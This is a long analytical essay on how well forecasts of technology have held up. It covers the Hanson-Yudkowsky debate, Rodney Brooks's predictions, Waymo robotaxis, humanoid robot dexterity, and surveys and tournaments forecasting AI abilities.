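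Studying the past can lead to dramatic forecasts as well as cautious ones. Brooks studies Unix and air travel and expects a new technology to take more than fifty years to reshape the economy. Hanson studied farming and industry and expected an economy that doubles within a month. More reassuringly, he thought it unlikely that a single AI in a basement would take over the world, because the groups that started each leap had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else each time.

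Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's cases were too few and too different from one another. He argues that the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, works for problems that closely resemble earlier ones, such as Kahneman's curriculum project (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). For something new, he prefers to reason about causes, even if this yields only rough conclusions. The pace at which computer chips improved, for example, depended on the human engineers who designed them. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the design work, he would expect chips to improve faster, whatever the past trend.

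Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some details, and that the right details to ignore depend on the question. Someone packing a hammer cares about its weight and size, while someone decorating a wall with it cares about its colour and texture. For the growth of machine intelligence, he relied on concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested those concepts on other cases. He thought Yudkowsky's concepts had no such record. But he was not very confident that his series would continue, and put the chance that it would fail to at between a quarter and a half.

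In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One person compares the arrival of superintelligence to farming, and another to religious prophecies of a new world, none of which have come true. Yudkowsky would compare it to the origin of life. Each comparison supports the answer its author already expected, and the past can't show which comparison is right. Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection and had offered many other arguments.

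Yudkowsky is right that a reference class needs a reason behind it, but his own method has the same weakness, because people can also choose a causal story to suit their conclusion. It helps to ask what delayed the old technology and whether the same cause applies to the new one. Factories kept old controllers because replacing them was expensive and disruptive. The same expense and disruption will also slow the spread of robots. They hardly affect a lawyer who opens a chatbot in a browser, but they do matter if her firm has to reorganise around the chatbot.

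### An experiment with analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies systematically. They described eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the ones that had already happened and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

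Some experts chose an outcome. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each one was from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome it matched. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and the structured method 46%. When an expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the method was right 60% of the time, though this is based on only 23 forecasts. In the 22 cases where the experts' own predictions contradicted their analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule 45%.

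The experiment was small, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Experts who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters anyway. Success with pay disputes also doesn't guarantee success with AI, since pay disputes are common and closely resemble one another. The safest lesson is to compare several analogies, because people tend to find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. A forecaster estimating how fast AI will spread should list the Falcon 9 and the chatbot alongside the B-52, and rate the similarities before looking at the dates.

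### "This time is different"

A reader commenting on Brooks's four time scales asked whether the intervals were getting shorter. The reader suggested that cars took 50 years to become commonplace and that generative AI might take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his examples. He added that people like to believe they live at a special time, and that the comment proved him right about their will to believe.

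People often make this mistake, and a forecaster who claims an exception should have to justify it. But the reader asked about something measurable, and Brooks answered with a theory about the reader's motives. If disagreeing with him confirms his theory, no reader's disagreement could count against it, which is his own complaint about people who imagine magic. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults faster than personal computers reached 20%, which is some evidence for the reader's view, though the small share of working hours spent using it supports Brooks.

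Hanson gave a similar warning in 2008, predicting that people would make excuses for treating the next great change as an exception, as they had during the dotcom boom. But he also advised readers to keep "a wary open mind".

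## Have forecasts about robots been too optimistic?

A chart in the MarketWatch story about jobs was one of the forecasts that provoked Brooks in 2017. It appeared to show the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States falling from 1 million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years, because robots would do the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Grounds Maintenance Workers*, the country had 1,299,200 such jobs in 2025. The bureau expects 5% more by 2035 because homeowners and large institutions want more landscaping.

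The forecast will almost certainly miss its earlier deadline of 2027. To meet the later one, 2037, employers would have to cut 24% of the remaining jobs every year from 2025. The bureau's projection is only a forecast too, but the trend in employment would have to reverse very sharply for the chart to prove correct.

The chart's makers had used Frey and Osborne's probabilities that machines could do various jobs. The 50,000 remaining jobs are 5% of a million, so the makers seem to have read a 95% chance that machines could do this job as a loss of 95% of the jobs. This is like taking a 95% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 95% of the day.

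Brooks objected that no robots were doing grounds work in 2017 and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration. He exaggerated, because Husqvarna had sold a robot lawnmower since 1995. But grounds workers also prune trees, plant flowers, spray pesticides, clear snow and dig graves. A landscaping firm that buys robot mowers may employ fewer people, or it may take on more lawns with the same staff.

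### Driverless taxis

Forecasts about self-driving cars had earlier deadlines. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 such predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks reported in January 2026 that none of those 18 had come true. Many people would dispute his strict definition of self-driving, but several well-known promises failed by any definition.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi company in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with a Waymo service at the end of October. The table compares some of the industry's promises with the results.

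| Who, and when | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| Elon Musk, for Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxi service until 2025, when Tesla started with about 30 cars in Austin and an employee in each |
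| Musk, 2025 | 500 cars in Austin, and six more cities, by the end of the year | By November he was aiming to double the Austin fleet, to about 60; no service in the six cities |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more American cities in 2026 | All five by September 2026, and several others |
| Waymo, February 2026 | More than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo | Nine more American cities by late October |

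Waymo kept its promises when it named a few cities and gave itself a year. By then it had a working service that it could copy from one city to the next. When it made its 2018 plan, the service barely existed, and seven years later its fleet was still far smaller than planned. But a short deadline doesn't make a promise reliable, as Tesla showed in 2025. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver on board or in a car close behind.

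Waymo publishes little about the size of its fleet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with smaller numbers elsewhere. The estimates total at least 3,600. Brooks quotes a similar estimate of about 1,800 from August 2025, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year.

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulator data to show that Californians took 1.53 million rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only 8% above their April peak. Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July.

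Waymo still seems to lose a lot of money. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the division has other businesses, so Waymo's share of the loss is unclear. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. The cars work, and a growing number of people use them, but Waymo has yet to show that it can run them at a profit.

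Waymo's safety record is very good. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 instead of 58.

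Waymo made this comparison itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that research on an earlier part of the record has passed peer review and that Waymo must report crashes to federal authorities. Analysts quoted there warn that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The data also cover too few miles to compare deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

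### The people who help the cars

Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups of people who help Waymo's driverless cars operate. Customer agents talk to passengers. When a car's software can't confidently choose what to do, remote staff look through its cameras and give it an instruction, such as to turn left instead of right. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, earn around $20 for going to a stuck car and, for example, shutting a door that a passenger left open.

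Brooks saw what looked like remote assistance outside his house in November 2025. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more, and he made it back up each time. Then it waited, turned partway round, paused, and drove off uphill. He infers that a person had finally told the car which way to point. A human driver, he says, would have understood at once that the truck wasn't going to move.

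In January 2026 Brooks wrote that cars like these were believed to need remote help every few miles. The rate in the California data is much lower. Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, which is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. If Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles are about right, that is less than one stop per car per day. The true rate would be higher if staff also advise moving cars and the regulator's count omits those cases.

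A low average is little use when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but also to ask a person for confirmation in some cases. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross, and others that stopped in the middle of the intersection.

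Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in so close together that staff fell behind. Suppose 20 people could each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 50 came in each minute, the queue would grow by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars would be waiting. Cars stuck at an intersection also block the cars behind them, some of which may be Waymos that then need help too. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull over.

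Remote assistance is cheap because a few people can look after many cars, as long as the cars get into trouble at different times. A power cut, a flood or an earthquake gets many cars into trouble at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why cars designed to cross dark intersections stopped in them.

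Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and would now tell the cars about power cuts so they could act more decisively (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). Brooks compares the checks to a debugging feature that engineers forgot to make unnecessary before expanding. He also worries about Waymo's plan to train more police and firefighters to deal with its cars, since they would have other things to do after an earthquake. He is right about the risk, but an overcautious rule for dark signals is easier to correct than an inability to see them, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage.

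### Is this the driverless car that companies promised?

Brooks argues that when he made his predictions in 2018, a self-driving car meant one that took people wherever they told it to go with no further human control. People also expected to own such cars. Engineers grade automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, a car drives without needing a person to take over, but only in certain areas or weather. Brooks thinks Waymo's service looks like level 4 but falls somewhat short because the cars call for help.

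SAE J3016, the standard that defines these levels, doesn't support him on that point. Its 2021 edition distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice and the car still drives itself. A level 4 car may have remote assistance. Waymo's staff can tell a car to go left round an obstacle, but the car has to do the steering, and it has to brake if a child runs into the road. A radio link would be too slow and unreliable for remote staff to do that safely for thousands of cars.

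Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company, whose warehouse carts run without remote operators. But anyone in the warehouse can grab a cart and redirect it, so the carts also get help from people nearby.

The dispute is partly about which promise people have in mind. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself anywhere while the owner sleeps, and those who promised one by 2020 were wrong. But driverless taxis now operate in 15 cities. Investors hoped to save the driver's wages. Waymo must have saved most of them, since its cars average less than one stop each per day, though it has new costs for sensors, cleaning, charging and support. A city that wants transport it can rely on in a disaster has good reason to side with Brooks.

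The industry was too optimistic by five years or more about when driverless taxis would arrive, and far too optimistic about how many there would be. But the missed deadlines did not mean that driverless taxis would never work. Waymo runs a service in San Francisco, and Brooks, a sceptic, had expected nothing like it before 2032.

### Can robots learn dexterity by watching?

Brooks doubts that companies which found it so difficult to automate cars will master humanoid robots quickly. A car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes), and he points out that a humanoid has around 80 joints. He made the detailed case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025.

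His argument starts from the promise by makers of humanoids that one robot can take over almost any manual job without changes to the workplace. The head of Figure, a Californian company, speaks of one robot doing millions of tasks, and Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could bring in $30 trillion. Unlike a specialised machine, which needs only to do its own job, such a robot would need to be about as good with its hands as a person.

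Robot hands have improved slowly. In 1961, Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled arm at MIT that could stack blocks. A few years later, engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that open and close. It is still the most common robot hand, and one German firm sells more than 1,000 versions. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Suction cups have improved much more, partly because shippers switched to soft packages that suit them.

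Companies now hope that learning will succeed where engineering did not. Programs learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write prose from a great many examples, so a robot might learn to use its hands from huge quantities of video. Brooks replies that people gave each of those programs a lot of help. Before a speech program learns anything, engineers cut the sound into slices about 25 milliseconds long and separate the frequencies. Image programs have a built-in structure, inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys, that lets them recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Language models start with text that a separate program has divided into common words and parts of words.

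Engineers could prepare sound, pictures and text in these ways because people had spent a century or more learning to record and transmit them. We have no comparable technology for touch, so we can't record what a mechanic feels when a bolt begins to slip and play it back to someone else.

This is the weakest part of the case, because three successes that used special preparation don't show that every success needs it. In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network without the cat-inspired structure could match the best image programs if it had enough training pictures. People still helped by designing it to cut each picture into small squares, but more data had replaced much of the help.

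### The numb fingertips

Brooks is more persuasive about how much people rely on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she takes about four times as long, although she can see normally and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn a match the right way round.

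Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, out of roughly 17,000 in the hairless skin of the hand. Some detect a steady push, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Researchers have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Other sensors in muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

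In 2025 Figure announced that it would teach its robots new skills from videos of people at work, shot from the worker's point of view. Tesla was moving in the same direction, having workers fold T-shirts while wearing five cameras on a helmet and backpack. Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data, because video does not directly record how hard a hand is gripping. Two people can look identical on film while one grips an egg gently and the other is about to crush it.

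Another common method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. The robot records the movements and learns to imitate them. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, says that operators typically repeat a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. They can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, get no sense of touch and have little control over individual fingers. He guesses from videos that they work to within one to three centimetres. Folding towels makes a good demonstration despite these limits because a towel is soft, a pinch will hold it, and a camera can show whether it is flat.

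Brooks thinks the problem can be solved. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand sits about 10 centimetres from a person's hand and copies its movements. The person feels some of the forces on the robot's joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers record touch. He suggests that big companies and investors would reach their goals sooner if they spent a fifth as much but gave all of it to university researchers. He is a former professor, which may bias him towards this view.

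Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robot-learning systems learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next movement from current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it. Someone reaching into a bag for keys expects to feel cloth, then metal, then the shape of the right key, and acts differently at each stage. A robot that only copied the hand's motion would pull out whatever was there. This objection is less certain than the one about touch, because Brooks says only that people "probably" work this way, and a learned policy can include memory and stages.

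### Objections from his readers

One reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch yet lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that videos show her using her hands very differently from other people. She could not do many factory or nursing jobs, which humanoids are supposed to take over unchanged. This is a good reply to the claim that robots can match people without touch, but it doesn't show that a robot needs touch to be useful, and the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match.

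Another reader observed that a person who loses her sense of touch struggles partly because she learned the task using touch, and that a machine could learn with different sensors from the start, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks accepted this and said he was ruling out only ordinary cameras used alone. That makes his case narrower than his title, which says today's humanoids won't learn dexterity.

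A third reader asked whether a robot could be worth having if it worked at half a person's speed but ran day and night. Brooks said he wasn't arguing about speed. But he had just told the reader who mentioned Stenger that humanoids had to match human speed, and in January he listed "painfully slow" grasping among the reasons not to believe the companies. How much speed matters depends on the job, and a robot that takes three hours to tidy a kitchen overnight may suit its owner perfectly.

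The best objection came from a reader playing devil's advocate. Many experts used to say that a machine could never master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machine has never seen or felt. Brooks admits in the same essay that language models surprised him and almost everyone else by doing without such experience. Video might likewise turn out to contain enough information about touch, since a finger turns pale as it presses harder and a sponge changes shape.

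The reader also replied that language models learned from an internet full of text, while there is no equivalent store of skilled hand movements that includes the forces. Physical mistakes, such as breaking a plate, also do more harm than misspelling a word. So the success of language models is a good reason not to call video hopeless, but we can't use it to predict when video will work.

### When a walking robot falls

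Dexterous hands wouldn't make a humanoid safe to stand next to. People walk efficiently because their springy tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Brooks says most humanoids are stiff and stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If the correction fails, the heavy metal legs may already be moving fast and can hit anyone nearby.

Small humanoids look harmless when they topple over, but Brooks warns against judging large ones by them. If a robot becomes *s* times as big in every direction, its volume and therefore its mass grow by *s*³. Moving it with the same acceleration takes *s*³ times the force, and he reckons the energy in the same proportion:

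- 50% bigger: 1.5³ = 3.375 times
- twice as big: 2³ = 8 times

The real increase is larger. A leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by *s*², so a bigger robot needs proportionally thicker legs, which make it heavier still. Energy depends on distance as well as force. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it releases 16 times the energy when it hits the floor.

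Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized robot that is walking. An emergency stop button, which factory robots must have, may increase the danger, since a balancing robot can fall over when it loses power. Lighter robots are less dangerous, and Brooks says many manufacturers are building them. But a light robot can't carry much or support an old person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs its makers have in mind.

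A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories already keep many industrial robots away from people, so humanoids can start out separated too. The commenter gave 24 months, or late 2027, as a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure, at least in industry. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. Wheels are another way to address the safety problem, and Brooks expects many robots that people call humanoids to have them.

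### What the robot builders have achieved

The companies have made more progress than Brooks's account suggests. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops general-purpose software for robots, tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. Two-armed wheeled robots put dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket, although they often made mistakes. In November 2025, the company reported that a newer model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

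The newer model had learned partly from its own attempts, as well as from human demonstrations and corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled its rate of work and roughly halved its failures. Practice answers part of Brooks's complaint about data, because a robot that crushes a cup learns that it squeezed too hard, even if it could not have learned this from video.

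Around July 2026, Brooks was still complaining that companies film their humanoids in "homes" that are really film sets, with wide walkways and no people. The complaint doesn't apply to Physical Intelligence, which tested its robots in real homes, but those robots had wheels and two-fingered grippers. Google DeepMind used the same kind of gripper, on robot arms without wheels, to fold an origami fox in March 2025. These results are good evidence that learning works, but they give little reason to think a robot needs legs or five fingers.

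Humanoids have also done some paid work. Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. Agility announced that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both companies were describing their own products, and both robots repeated a narrow task. Still, these reports contradict the first of twelve objections Brooks published in January 2026, which was that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work.

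Two more of the twelve were out of date. Brooks wrote that humanoids can't get up after a fall or recharge themselves. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree showed one getting up by itself, and UBTech, also Chinese, showed one changing its own battery. Others on his list are harder to dismiss, including the dangers of walking robots and the lack of robots that physically help frail people. In mid-2026 he still knew of no robot that could reliably do even one task of that kind, such as helping someone out of bed.

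Figure seems to have accepted Brooks's point about touch. In October 2025, a few weeks after his essay, it introduced a robot with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a force of three grams. In January 2026 it showed this robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher in about four minutes, with no one controlling it. If robots with such sensors become dexterous, Brooks will have been right that they needed a sense of touch, but he will have overestimated how long they would take to get it.

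Tesla has fallen far short of its targets for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Musk hoped in March 2025 to build about 5,000 that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still at the research stage and wasn't doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. Many buyers were laboratories or wanted a robot for entertainment, so shipments are a poor measure of useful work.

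Robot demonstrations are hard to judge because a hidden person may be doing the difficult part. When Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024, employees helped control them remotely. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid called NEO. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried one, and a person with a headset controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X openly told customers that its staff could take control of the robot for chores it hadn't learned.

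Brooks goes further and writes that companies use teleoperation for all the manipulation they demonstrate in person, and that all current plans for robots in customers' homes rely on it. He doesn't list the demonstrations, so "all" is hard to check. But teleoperation matters much more in these robots than in a Waymo. A Waymo gets advice about once every 200 miles and drives itself the rest of the time, while the person operating NEO supplied the skill the robot was meant to have. Someone who buys such a robot is hiring a remote worker who can also see inside the house.

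Some people in the industry share Brooks's doubts. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, calls humanoids the right idea but says the technology isn't good enough yet. Dogrusoz compares them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. The comparison is somewhat hopeful because Apple later made the iPhone, though that took another fourteen years. When Brooks was raising money for his carts, investors repeated forecasts that humanoids would fill most human jobs within two years. Those forecasts look as wrong as the chart about groundskeepers.

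### What would show that Brooks is wrong?

In 2025 Brooks predicted that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." The prediction has a clear date, but "pathetic" is vague. He adds that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic, so he could claim to be right even after a great deal of progress. Robot makers could equally call a modest improvement a major success.

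Holson has proposed fifteen tasks that would make the dispute more definite. An eight-year-old can do all of them, and they include hanging up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, about three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could do several of the tasks, including using a key and washing a greasy frying pan. It had trained them on each task, and they succeeded in roughly half of their attempts. That is fast progress on a test chosen by sceptics, but robots trained on the published tasks may still do badly on tasks they haven't practised.

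A fair test would therefore use similar tasks that the developers hadn't seen, in homes and workplaces that were new to the robot. At least one task should require the robot to find an object by feel, such as a key at the bottom of a bag. Brooks would clearly be wrong if, by the end of 2035, customers could buy a robot that did most of these tasks at half a person's speed or better, with no remote operator and few breakages. He would clearly be right if the robots on sale could still do little more than pinch, lift and put down. If they did well at cooking and laundry but couldn't fasten a button or thread a cable, both sides would have a reasonable argument.

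A machine that does a job without needing hands shouldn't count against him. A better suction cup could replace all the human packers in a warehouse without bringing robots any closer to human dexterity, just as a dishwasher cleans plates without fingers. A teleoperated robot shouldn't count either, however skilful it looks.

In the September essay, Brooks also made the more specific claim that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. One customer could disprove this by showing, before the end of 2035, that such robots had earned back their full cost, including repairs and the wages of anyone who helped them.

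## Have forecasts of AI's intellectual abilities been too optimistic?

The first forecasts about thinking machines were as over-optimistic as anything robot makers have promised. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event that gave AI its name. They thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop as one of its five case studies.

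In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped write some of the earliest AI programs, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon gave machines twenty years to become able to do every job that people did, but by 1985 they could do very little of that work.

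Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s, when many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it put off funders. Simon's forecast was worse but more useful, because anyone could see in 1985 that it had failed, whereas Minsky never said what would count as a substantial solution.

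### Always twenty years away?

In 2015 Brooks cited Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, to show that experts just guess. They worked from 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecast gave a range and the 50% year if it gave a year with a 50% chance. Some forecasters meant a machine slightly below human level and others meant a superintelligence, but he did not adjust their dates because there were about as many of each.

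The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of the 62 labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert"). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasters predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their own expected death, so the data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

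Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, but they had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the predictor was an expert. Brooks was counted once as an expert and once as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

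Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession, and the groups no longer looked alike. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years out. Someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that working on AGI makes people optimistic.

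The habit of saying "about twenty years" therefore still appears after the correction, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. That forecast was plainly wrong in 1965, but someone who made it in 2010 was predicting a date around 2030 and may turn out to be right.

### What AI researchers expected

Published predictions come mostly from people who want to publish them. Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led several large surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

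In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The forecast moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, and ChatGPT came out during that time.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines that could do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than for machines that could do every task. This makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task in a job can do the job. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when machines will have these abilities.

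The answers to their questions about particular tasks are easier to check. On one 2016 questionnaire, the same researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about mathematics. The typical researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could by then. They expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, routinely and unaided, in about 2059, but AI began proving important theorems more than thirty years before that.

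### A tournament in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar split. In 2022, 169 forecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

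| Test | What it involves | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems with free-form answers | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance, which AI reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

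Four surprises in a row are stronger evidence of a forecasting mistake than one, since events given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would turn out as they did (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and the specialists' figures would imply about 1 in 500. But the results were not independent, since better language models raise all four scores at once, so the forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress rather than four separate ones.

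They had also had a warning from an earlier contest, described in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. The true scores were at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in machinery, the same pattern as in the forecasts about laundry and theorems. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

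The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions so far and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A rule that simply extended existing trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that a later panel, which included AI scientists, economists and people from industry, was asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by mid-2026. Those models had not yet beaten superforecasters, so 2028 could still prove correct,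 but the public's 2033 looks late.

### The people who expected the most

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the world soon have done better at predicting its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents predicted a top score of 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their predictions were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

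They were less accurate about what would happen outside the tests. Although they were unusually bullish, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of only $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published new forecasts in January 2026. By February she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

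*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month, with figures that readers could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by the AI Futures Project, estimated for each figure how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
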